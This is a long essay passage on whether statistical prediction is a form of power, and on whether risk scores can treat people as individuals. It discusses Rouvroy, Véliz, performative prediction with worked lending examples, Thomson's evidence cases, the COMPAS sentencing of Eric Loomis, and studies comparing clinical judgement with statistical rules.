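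Rouvroy's argument relies on a contrast between prediction and law. A law against theft threatens to punish thieves but leaves people able to steal. A court then hears the thief's account of what happened, and he may even argue that the law is wrong. If a shop instead keeps its door locked to anyone whose profile resembles those of past thieves, the man outside hasn't disobeyed anything, nobody asks what he came for, and he couldn't break the rule even to protest against it. Rouvroy therefore defends slow courts and imperfect enforcement, which look like defects, because the delay gives people time to dispute both the facts and the rule.

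This also separates her from critics who fear that surveillance makes people conform. She argues that people can adapt only to a norm they can recognise, and that a profile built from thousands of obscure correlations doesn't give them one. That seems right for a secret fraud score but not for a credit score, which many people work hard to protect. She is also less critical of ordinary metrics than Nguyen is, since staff who are ranked by an agreed measure can at least argue about it.

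In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, an interview in the Green European Journal, Antoinette Rouvroy describes an insurer that counts staying up all night to watch films among the signs of an early death. The insurer may cancel a customer's life insurance as if the danger had already come true, although insurance is meant to share risks among people who don't know which of them will be harmed.

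Rouvroy explicitly sets aside whether the predictions are valid, so no accuracy figure can refute her. But the man outside the shop would surely care whether the lock stops 1 honest customer for every 10 thieves or 10 for every thief. Her description is also dated in one respect. Data behaviourism ignored what people said, whereas a shop could now use a language model to ask the man what he came for and take his answer into account. She could reply that the system would treat his words as one more sign of theft and only change his score, whereas a court that heard him out could change its reading of the rule because of what he said.

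Mühlhoff places the power one step earlier, in the inference itself, and holds ordinary users partly responsible for it. *The Ethics of AI* uses the term predictive privacy for what is at stake when, for example, a social media platform infers some users' sexual orientation from what others disclosed. The ability to withdraw consent does little for users who never stated their orientation, because they have nothing to delete and the estimates hardly change when someone who did state hers deletes it. Mühlhoff concludes that responsibility has to be collective, since the more privileged users of digital media unintentionally supply data that let companies manipulate and discriminate against people around the world. Rouvroy similarly thinks the European Union's data protection law focuses too much on the individual.

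Inferring things about a person from other people's records is sometimes acceptable. A doctor who suspects diabetes from a patient's symptoms relies on what doctors have learned from thousands of other cases, and may discover something the patient never disclosed. But the patient came for a diagnosis, and the doctor has to keep it confidential. The objection is much stronger when the person didn't ask for the inference, is never told about it and could be harmed by it.

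### Forecasts as commands

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, extends the argument to predictions made without computers. She writes in *Prophecy* (2026), "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" (quoted in Martin Cohen's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future*, The Philosopher, 2026). She illustrates this with a story about the French king Louis XI, whose astrologer had correctly predicted a lady's death. Alarmed, the king arranged to have the astrologer thrown out of a window at his signal, but first asked him how long he had left to live. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, and Louis never gave the signal. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz describes this prediction as the astrologer's life insurance.

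In *Predictions are Commands* (Blackman, 2026), she reads the claim that "AI adoption is inevitable" in the same way. Managers who believe it buy AI to avoid being left behind, and adoption follows. SuperSummary's *Prophecy* lists mortgage lending among her other cases, because refusing someone credit can cause the trouble the lender expected.

A command, however, needs someone to hear it. The king heard the astrologer, and the managers hear the technology executives, but a mortgage applicant who never sees the score can't obey it. The loan officer obeys it, and the applicant bears the consequences.

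Véliz also claims that forecasts about people become more accurate because somebody is determining what they will do, not because anyone is discovering it. Her extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict. But if researchers keep their forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known, accurate forecasts can't have caused those outcomes. Another institution may have narrowed people's choices, as the prison does, but the forecast didn't. The claim therefore holds only for forecasts that somebody acts on, and even these don't always come true. Muhammad Ali predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier in 1971, but Véliz herself says the prediction motivated Frazier to fight harder than ever, and Ali lost.

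She advises people to treat predictions as invitations to defiance and to spend less effort on forecasting the future than on building it. Cohen answers that people trying to stop the bombing of civilians or the extermination of indigenous peoples have to care about possible futures and about worldly power.

These critics would object differently to a betting company that forecasts which customers are about to quit and sends each of them a free bet. Zuboff would object that the company is changing what its customers do for its own profit, so a customer who ignored the free bet would have escaped the main harm. Mühlhoff would say he had still been harmed if the company had inferred a gambling problem from what other customers disclosed. Rouvroy would point out that nobody asked him why he wanted to stop. Véliz would see "likely to quit" more as an instruction to the marketing department than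 as a finding about him.

They also differ in how well the forecasts must work for the criticism to hold. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts as warnings. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". Companies have every reason to exaggerate their power over what people buy, and alarmed critics who believe the exaggeration help to promote it.

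This objection damages Zuboff's argument most because, as Morozov complains, she draws her main conclusions from what technology executives say. It damages Rouvroy's least, because the shop door stays locked even if the prediction is bad. Mühlhoff can show that people have lost a secret only if the inferences beat guessing, although a wrong guess can also hurt someone. Véliz already treats executives' forecasts as marketing, so she partly agrees with Vinsel. His point is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from the sellers, but it can't show that a particular boast is false. Several boasts about AI that sounded absurd when he coined the word in 2021 have since come true.

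### Forecasts that make themselves true

Computer scientists have given an exact form to the idea that a forecast can change what it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Machine learning normally assumes that people would have behaved in the same way whichever model the analyst had chosen. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for the settings of the model and D(θ) for the distribution of traits and outcomes that results when an institution acts on that model. The model's performative risk is

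PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is one person's traits and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures the model's error for that person. Performative risk is therefore the model's average error among people it has already affected. The settings θ appear twice because changing θ changes both the forecasts and the outcomes used to test them.

A lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest is a simple case, since higher interest makes a loan harder to repay. Say that for one group of borrowers the chance of default is

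p = 0.10 + 0.5 × f,

where f is the risk that the lender forecasts. If it forecast no risk at all, it would charge its lowest rate and 10% of them would default. If it forecasts 10%, the higher rate pushes defaults up to 15%. The analyst concludes that the forecast was too low and raises it to 15%, which produces defaults of 17.5%. The next two rounds produce 18.75% and about 19.4%. The forecasts are closing in on the one that confirms itself:

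f = 0.10 + 0.5 × f, so f = 0.20.

Suppose a lender predicts that 20% of a group of borrowers will default, and sets their interest rate accordingly. Only 10% would have defaulted otherwise, but the rate the lender sets because of its forecast raises the share to 20%. The forecast then matches the outcome, so the analyst has nothing to correct, and an auditor who checked only whether the score was calibrated would find no fault with it.

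Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the outcomes it brings about. They prove that repeated refitting settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. In the loan example, one extra point of forecast risk adds only half a point of real risk, so each refit halves the remaining gap.

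A stable model need not have the smallest error. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. In the loan example, the average squared error is 0.10 + 0.30 × f. It is 0.16 at the self-confirming forecast of 20% and 0.10 if the lender forecasts zero for everyone. The zero forecast is wrong, because 10% of the borrowers would still default. It has the smaller error because it leads to fewer defaults, and a group that nearly always repays is easier to predict.

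Reducing error can also make people more different from one another. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same mathematics applies to a video site. If the site promoted a crime series equally to everyone, 70% of one group of viewers and 30% of another would watch it. Instead, it promotes the series more to people with higher forecasts, which raises or lowers each group's viewing by a fifth of the gap between its forecast and 50%. The self-confirming forecasts are then 75% and 25%. Forecasts of about 83% and 17% would lead to actual viewing of about 77% and 23%, so they exaggerate the difference between the groups. But their squared error is slightly smaller, because they drive the groups further apart and make each one easier to predict.

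Ordinary refitting wouldn't produce those exaggerated forecasts. But a site that tried many models on live users and kept the one with the smallest error could end up with them if viewers responded strongly enough, without anyone intending to change what people watch. This is close to what Zuboff fears.

Cut-offs can make the results more erratic, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, because a tiny change in a forecast can change the decision. Suppose the lender charges its ordinary rate below a forecast of 15% and a higher rate from 15% upwards, and that the same borrowers would default 10% of the time at the ordinary rate and 20% of the time at the higher one. Then a forecast of 10% would come true, and so would a forecast of 20%. The lender can't use accuracy to choose between them, but the borrowers are much better off with the first. This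 is the clearest sense in which a forecaster has power over people, since it can choose between two equally correct forecasts, and its choice determines which rate the borrowers are charged and how often they default.

If the lender instead offers debt advice when the forecast is 15% or higher, and the advice cuts defaults from 20% to 10%, no single forecast comes true. A forecast of 20% leads to advice, so 10% default, while a forecast of 10% leads to no advice, so 20% default. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from loops of this kind that published economic forecasts necessarily defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023), by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, recounts how other scholars answered him by showing that a self-confirming forecast exists as long as outcomes respond continuously to the forecast. The debt-advice example doesn't meet that condition, because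 defaults drop abruptly from 20% to 10% once the forecast reaches 15%.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how forecasts influence outcomes, but adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the lender could forecast just under 15% for half the borrowers and exactly 15% for the rest. The first half would get no advice and default at 20%, while the second half would get advice and default at 10%. The average would be 15%, as forecast, but only because half the borrowers went without useful advice.

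Such effects also make it harder for an institution to learn from its own files. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. If a lender's files contain only borrowers who were charged a high interest rate, and 20% of them defaulted, the lender can't tell whether they would have defaulted anyway or whether the high rate caused half of the defaults. It would have to charge some of them less to find out.

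*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes this research for treating performativity as a technical problem to solve, when performativity calls for continuous involvement by institutions. The loan example supports this criticism. The 0.5 in the formula depends on both the borrowers and how steeply the lender raises its interest rates. Charging everyone the same rate would remove the feedback, but the lender would then have to make careful borrowers pay for other people's defaults or refuse riskier borrowers. Better mathematics can't determine which of these policies to choose.

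### Forecasts that help the people in them

Some forecasts are meant to turn out false. A hospital system warns staff that a patient in intensive care is likely to get worse so that they will prevent it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) groups such warnings with predictive policing and forecasts of which customers will leave, because all of them are meant to trigger an action that lowers the predicted risk. The hospital's warning is a command, in the sense used in *Prophecy*, to a nurse, and the patient would welcome it.

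Doctors and teachers also exercise power over people, so showing that prediction is a form of power isn't enough to show that it is wrong. That also depends on what the institution does with the forecast, and whether the person would want that or could refuse it. A lender could respond to the same 20% default risk by charging a higher interest rate or by offering advice.

Ethics Unwrapped's *The Perils of AI Predictions* quotes a passage from *Prophecy* in which Véliz writes that institutions would be less interested in watching people if they weren't trying to predict their lives. Even a forecast meant to help someone needs records, and the records a hospital uses to predict a patient's decline would also interest an insurer. This is a good argument for strict limits on who may reuse the records, but a weak one against using them to alert a nurse, because a patient who understood the risk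 of reuse would very probably still want the nurse to come.

Acting on helpful forecasts can also make later forecasts misleading. Say that 30% of patients with certain readings would die without prompt treatment, and that treatment cuts this to 10%. If a hospital refits its model on its own recent records, the new model will estimate these patients' risk at 10%. It may then stop raising the alarm, and the death rate may climb back towards 30%. The solution is to estimate the risk patients would face without the system, even though a good system leaves fewer and fewer patients exposed to that risk.

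*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that accuracy becomes paradoxical once predictions determine how institutions intervene, and that an analyst can choose a loss function that rewards good outcomes as well as correct forecasts. Nearly everyone in a hospital agrees that a good outcome is a living patient, but a lender and a borrower may want different outcomes. The lender earns more from someone who barely manages to repay at a high rate than from someone who repays comfortably at a low one, so rewarding the lender's preferred outcomes could leave the borrower worse off.

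## Whether a statistical judgement can treat someone as an individual

Even if a lender means well, forecasts accurately and never changes anyone's behaviour, an applicant it refuses can still complain that it is judging her by what 200 other people did, when she may never have missed a payment herself. This is the central moral complaint behind the charge of statistical reductionism, which is that institutions treat people as nothing more than the measured traits they share with others. Lawyers and philosophers mostly discuss it in terms of the right to be treated as an individual. They disagree about what that right requires, and some of their answers raise problems for critics of tracking.

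### Why 95% can be too little to convict

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently decide to kill a third man while he is out hunting. Tice fires 95 shotgun pellets and Simonson fires 5. A single pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose gun it came from, but the probability that it was Tice's is 95%. In a survey Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 95% or less. She still expects readers to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder, though he is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

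A higher probability wouldn't help. Thomson compares the jury to Alfred, who knows that Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and concludes that Bert will lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred didn't know it in advance, and he still wouldn't have known it if Bert had held 5 of a million tickets. Alfred had a good reason for his belief, but it was true only by luck. Thomson sympathises with the view that a jury acts unjustly if its verdict is true only by luck, because other people will punish the defendant based on it.

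In such cases, Thomson suggests, people want evidence with the right causal connection to the crime. In another of her examples, a taxi weaving across the road at night causes an accident, and the only evidence against the Red Cab company is that it ran 60% of the town's cabs. A civil court needs only a probability above 50%, yet this evidence seems insufficient. If a witness said the cab looked red, that would supply the connection, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. So would evidence that Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, because the party would help explain the accident. Thomson calls this individualised evidence, and it can be numerical. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, the figures suggest an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the firm turned down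 a particular applicant.

Thomson concedes that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. Suppose a certain kind of witness is right 80% of the time. A jury that convicts on such a witness's identification, but acquits when statistics alone make guilt 95% likely, accepts a rate of 20 wrongful convictions in every 100 while rejecting a rate of 5. It is also hard to see why a verdict based on the witness depends less on luck, since the witness could be mistaken. Thomson answers that a jury can be more or less sure that the right causal connection exists, and that statistics can help it decide how sure to be. This makes her position consistent, but it gives an innocent defendant little reason to prefer the witness to the statistics.

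Facts about an applicant can be connected to the causes of a future default, even though nobody can have witnessed it. Having just lost a job is like the drunken party, because it would help explain a default. A missed payment may share a cause with later ones, such as a long-standing shortage of money. Renting a home may have no such connection. By Thomson's test, then, the lender's 20% mixes individualised evidence with bare statistics in unknown proportions. Less is also at stake, because refusing a loan doesn't declare anyone guilty. And a lender would soon go bankrupt if it had to be 95% sure of a default before it refused anyone.

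### The reference class problem

Suppose that 50 of the lender's 1,000 past borrowers were nurses and that 2 of those nurses defaulted. A new applicant who is a nurse has a 20% risk based on all past borrowers and a 4% risk based on nurses alone. If the lender's threshold is 15%, it refuses her when it ignores her occupation and lends to her when it considers her occupation. Both figures are correct and come from the same files. This is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data alone do not determine which group's rate gives the probability for a particular member.

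The scores are calibrated whether the lender gives all 1,000 borrowers 20% or gives the nurses 4% and the other 950 about 21%, so calibration doesn't settle the question. The narrower class is more useful for choosing whom to lend to. But suppose both nurses who defaulted were among ten on temporary contracts. If the applicant is a nurse on a temporary contract, her score is back at 20%, and the lender refuses her again. If one of those two had repaid, her score would be 10% and she would get the loan. If the lender keeps narrowing the class, it eventually reaches a group containing only the applicant, with no past borrowers to calculate a rate from.

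Groups can also overlap. Borrowers who recently moved house might have defaulted 30% of the time, and the lender might have records of only one nurse who had recently moved. A fitted formula will still give the next such applicant a score, because it assumes something about how the effects of nursing and moving combine. Analysts can test these assumptions on new cases and keep the formula that predicts best overall. This is a sensible way for a lender to choose a formula, but good average performance over many applicants doesn't establish that any one of them has a single true risk that the formula has found.

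Courts have faced the same difficulty. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), Renée Jorgensen describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips and was caught on one. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, which the trial court first estimated by taking the amount found on him and multiplying it by eight. After he appealed, prosecutors offered statistics on seizures from other smugglers who had used the same method and been arrested at the same airport. The appeal court rejected these as well, because they concerned drug trafficking "generally and not … Shonubi specifically".

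Jorgensen argues that the instability matters morally because it is reckless to harm someone on the basis of a belief that a little more information could overturn, and the worse the harm, the more robust the belief has to be. The lender's 20% estimate is fragile in this sense, since a single fact about the applicant's job cut it to 4%. But an institution could answer this objection by looking harder for facts that would change its estimate, which means collecting more data about people.

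### What the right might require

Computer scientists often use "individual fairness" for the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) distinguishes this from individualised justice, the idea that people deserve to have their cases assessed one by one. The lender satisfies the first principle when it gives the same score to everyone who shares the four traits it considers, but it may still fail the second because it decided in advance to ignore everything else about them.

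The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that anyone can assess a case without relying on what other cases were like. Even a loan officer who trusts an honest face is generalising from faces seen before. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore takes a modest view of the right to be treated as an individual. Under his 2011 definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, one person treats another as an individual if they use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Munch and Knudsen give the example of an admissions officer who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. On this account, the officer's fault is that he ignored better evidence, such as the CV. Similarly, a lender ought to ask about an applicant's job if it can easily do so.

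Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher at Harvard, objects that this treats a particular way of wronging people as a breach of a general duty of "epistemic conscientiousness", or care with evidence. A mechanic who ignores a car's service history makes the same kind of mistake without wronging the car. Eidelson's own account, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), starts from autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. He argues that treating people as individuals means giving due weight to what their choices reveal about them. If the nurse spent five years paying off her father's debts when she could have walked away, the lender should take that into account, even if few past borrowers did anything similar.

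Eidelson doesn't object to generalising. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he writes that respect for individuals "never requires excluding true and relevant facts". The article criticises US Supreme Court justices who think that government fails to treat people as individuals whenever it considers their race. Eidelson replies that where there is racial bias, a university may need to know an applicant's race to understand what her achievements show about her. His account is attractive, but his standard of "due weight" is vague. A bank making thousands of small loans can't study every applicant's life story, and the standard alone doesn't determine how much the bank has to find out.

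Munch and Knudsen object that violating someone's autonomy can't be the same as failing to treat them as an individual, because wrongly locking a person up does the first without necessarily doing the second. They propose that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents, in whichever capacity they act. People sometimes act through a group that has intentions of its own, and then it can be a mistake to ignore their membership. If directors approve a fraud together, for example, a court can reasonably consider what the board did. But the lender's 1,000 borrowers never acted together, and they are a group only because an analyst sorted them into one. Their record may reveal something about the applicant's circumstances, but it doesn't reveal her intentions.

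Jorgensen asks what people may fairly be made to answer for. She interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, so that one person's wrongdoing can't justify extra costs for another who merely resembles the wrongdoer. Police and courts may use statistical predictors, but only on three conditions:

- **Control.** People can deliberately change or avoid whatever counts against them.
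- **Transparency.** They can find out what counts, so that they can act on it or criticise it.
- **Burdens.** Any extra burden they can't avoid is outweighed by benefits to the same people.

These conditions rule out age, sex, race and signs of disadvantage, such as income and neighbourhood, as grounds for extra suspicion or punishment. They could permit a predictor like buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be preparation for a crime. Criminals may avoid any predictor they know about, but Jorgensen argues that this does no harm if the predictor is closely tied to the crime, because a would-be bomber who stops buying fertiliser has also become less dangerous.

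She acknowledges that the predictors her conditions allow may be too weak to justify using at all, and that tools that rely only on fixed traits currently predict better than those that add changeable ones. She designed the conditions for criminal law, where the state uses force, so they apply to lenders only by analogy. A record of missed payments would mostly satisfy the control condition, but renting would fail it for anyone who can't afford to buy.

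### When more tracking means more respect

Software can now compile a detailed profile of a person for a few dollars, which makes a great deal of relevant information available to lenders. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a lender that looks at only four traits therefore treats an applicant less as an individual than one that also studies her purchases, movements and posts. Critics of tracking such as Crawford, Zuboff and Rouvroy would deny that the second lender shows her more respect.

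A defender of the account could plausibly say that information obtained by prying isn't "reasonably" available. But then the limit comes from privacy, and treating people as individuals is still a reason to learn more about them. Critics of tracking could accept this and still object to the intrusion, just as a patient may reasonably refuse a genetic test that would make her diagnosis more specific to her. They would, however, have to give up the idea that collecting more data about people always reduces them further.

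Eidelson's account leads to a milder version of the same result, because tracking records people's choices. The books someone buys and the causes she supports may reveal more about how she has shaped her life than her income band does.

Jorgensen's account largely avoids this problem. She points out that statistical methods can already fit a sentence very closely to a defendant's traits, so their fault can't be a lack of personal detail. On her account, more data help only if they concern things that people can control and know will count. She also cites Barbara Underwood's warning against using behaviour that people generally regard as private, even when they can control it, because they would have to change their private lives to protect their scores. Machine learning makes matters worse when it finds surprising correlations, because conduct that seemed harmless at the time later counts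 against people. Critics of tracking who appeal to individuality should therefore prefer her account, although it makes the right to be treated as an individual depend less on how well an institution knows someone than on what it may hold against them.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years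 in prison and five years of supervision.

COMPAS can't identify an individual in that sense. Its guide describes risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups. The state's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Loomis argued on appeal that he had a right to an individualised sentence. He also objected that the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret and that the program factored in his sex.

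The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. In the majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that a score, considered along with other factors, helps to give a judge "as much information as possible" for an individualised sentence. This is very close to Lippert-Rasmussen's account. But the court also ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Reports must warn judges that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.

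These limits are hard to apply consistently. If two defendants differ only in their scores, say 3 and 9, then either the score determines a difference in how the judge treats them or it has no effect. Bradley also allows judges to use low scores to keep people out of prison who would otherwise have gone there. Someone with a high score then goes to prison when a person with the same record and a low score would not, although scores aren't supposed to decide who is imprisoned. The court didn't have to resolve this in Loomis's case, because the trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

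The case also involved the reference class problem. COMPAS compared Loomis with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked the program's accuracy for Wisconsin. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the judge couldn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about how the program used sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise men's scores. The state said it compared men with men and women with women, which would tend to give a man a lower score than a woman with the same answers, because men's records are worse on average. The court did not establish which description was correct, but it concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate.

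The philosophical accounts lead to different conclusions. For Lippert-Rasmussen, leaving out sex would be a fault if including it improves the forecast. Eidelson could also accept the use of sex, as long as the judge gave weight to Loomis's own choices. Many of the entries in the report concerned his conduct, including 12 previous arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Jorgensen would reject the score, because Loomis couldn't choose his sex and couldn't find out how the program weighted any factor. In a test she cites, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 25% of the white ones. COMPAS used up to 137 features, but a rule based only on age and number of previous convictions did at least as well.

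In *Beyond “Fairness”*, the philosopher Tashmia Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work to argue that a fairer and more accurate COMPAS would still violate the right to be treated as an individual. Sabera reasons that punishing people based on predictions conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that nobody should suffer more punishment than they deserve. But this view only sets an upper limit on punishment. Loomis faced a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and if he deserved at least the eleven he got, a high score could only have denied him leniency. Sabera's conclusion therefore also requires that it be wrong to deny someone leniency because of what other people did. Jorgensen supports a version of this claim, warning that benefits for people with low scores go mainly to those who have had easier lives.

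Tatiana Dancy, in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026), worries about the inputs to such scores. Parental neglect, domestic violence and relatives' crimes can all raise a person's predicted risk, so the software may treat people as predestined to offend. "Predestined" is too strong for a score that leaves a substantial chance of not reoffending. But a judge who sentences a defendant more harshly because his parents neglected him punishes him for what other people did to him, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The same fact could instead be a reason to offer him treatment or housing. COMPAS reports include a separate assessment of such needs, and Loomis did not object to the court's using that part.

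## The case for statistical prediction over human judgement

Judges and parole boards have to guess whether someone will offend again, even without a risk score such as COMPAS. A doctor deciding whether to keep a depressed patient in hospital has to guess whether the patient would otherwise attempt suicide. Defenders of statistical prediction compare it with these guesses, while critics tend to compare it with careful attention to the individual. For about a century, the evidence has mostly favoured statistical prediction over professionals' guesses.

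### From parole boards to 136 studies

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by a professional, which he called clinical, with predictions made by applying a fixed rule, which he called statistical. Both methods use the same facts about a person to predict which of a few outcomes will occur, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and the rule did at least as well in nearly all of them.

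The earliest comparison of statistical prediction with human judgement was the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, were about as good as the count at recognising men who would succeed, but worse at recognising those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

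In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reviewing their personality tests, hobbies and an eight-page form about their lives. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of this kind on human health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), an earlier account of the same project, covers 136 studies. Rules were clearly more accurate in 64 of them, professionals were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64.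 A clear difference meant a gap at least as big as the one between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where professionals do better, but the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common. The professionals' experience and training made little difference.

In just over half of these studies, the rule was not clearly more accurate than the professional, so someone facing a single decision would often lose little by relying on a professional. Defenders of rules usually count ties in the rule's favour because rules are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Small gains in accuracy also add up over many cases, since an agency that makes 10,000 predictions a year would make 500 fewer mistakes if its accuracy rose by five percentage points.

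An earlier experiment found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as software. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's situation. Algorithms were also more accurate when both had more information about each defendant, which is evidence against the view that human judgement does best with a fuller picture.

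### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested an algorithm against judges' decisions in New York City bail hearings between 2008 and 2013. The judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail. The algorithm learned from the records of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law required judges to consider.

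In one simulation, the algorithm released as many people as the judges had but chose different ones, and crime fell by up to 24.7%. In another, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means missing a court date, so the figures include defendants who missed court because they couldn't get time off work. The judges made mistakes even with the highest-risk defendants. They released nearly half of those the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of the people released then missed court.

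A simulation like this has a serious problem, because nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared in court if a judge had released them. Suppose two young men have identical records, but one comes to the hearing with his mother and his employer, and the judge releases only him. He turns up for trial. An algorithm that uses only the records will predict that the other man would have turned up too, although the judge may have had a good reason to jail him.

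Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing judges who received cases more or less at random but differed in how many people they released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of every 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. Because the researchers know how all 900 behaved, they can calculate what would have happened if those 100 had also been jailed, and compare the result with the strict judge's. The algorithm prevented more crime than the strict judges did while jailing the same number of people.

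This comparison shows that an algorithm can choose better than judges whom else to jail, but it can't show the same for releasing people whom even the lenient judges jailed. The 41.9% figure therefore relies on estimating how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. The researchers tested how wrong these estimates would have to be to cancel the gains, and found that large gains remained under quite pessimistic assumptions. However, they simulated the algorithm's decisions, and a real court might not have followed them. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges in a later paper that algorithms in criminal justice have often helped less than people hoped and that some have done harm.

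### Different answers to the same case

The later paper also describes inconsistency, which is a problem even when nobody is biased on average. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. In one study they describe, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases.

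Clinicians are inconsistent too. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Every formula then matched the real diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on. The formulas contained no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's way of weighing the evidence consistently. According to Grove and Meehl, the effect is small, but 15 studies on various tasks have reproduced it.

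This evidence complicates the complaint that rules treat people as interchangeable. A defendant whose sentence depends on which judge hears the case isn't being judged on his circumstances either. Some disagreement between judges reflects different views about punishment, and a formula could remove it only by choosing one of those views for everybody. But if the same judge would give the same man four years on one day and six on another, the difference doesn't reflect a view about punishment.

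### Why rules win on average

Recht attributes these results to how researchers set up the contest, which he says nearly determines who wins. There are few possible outcomes, all the information the rule uses about a person is machine-readable, and the researchers score both sides by their average success over many cases.

Suppose 100 people have identical records and 70 of them succeed on parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. A judge who knows that about 70% succeed might try to reflect this by predicting success for 70 of them and failure for 30. If she can't tell who is who and picks at random, she will be right about

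0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

or 58% of the time. She does worse because each time she predicts failure she is betting against the odds. The rule does not try to find the 30 who will fail, and it gets all of them wrong.

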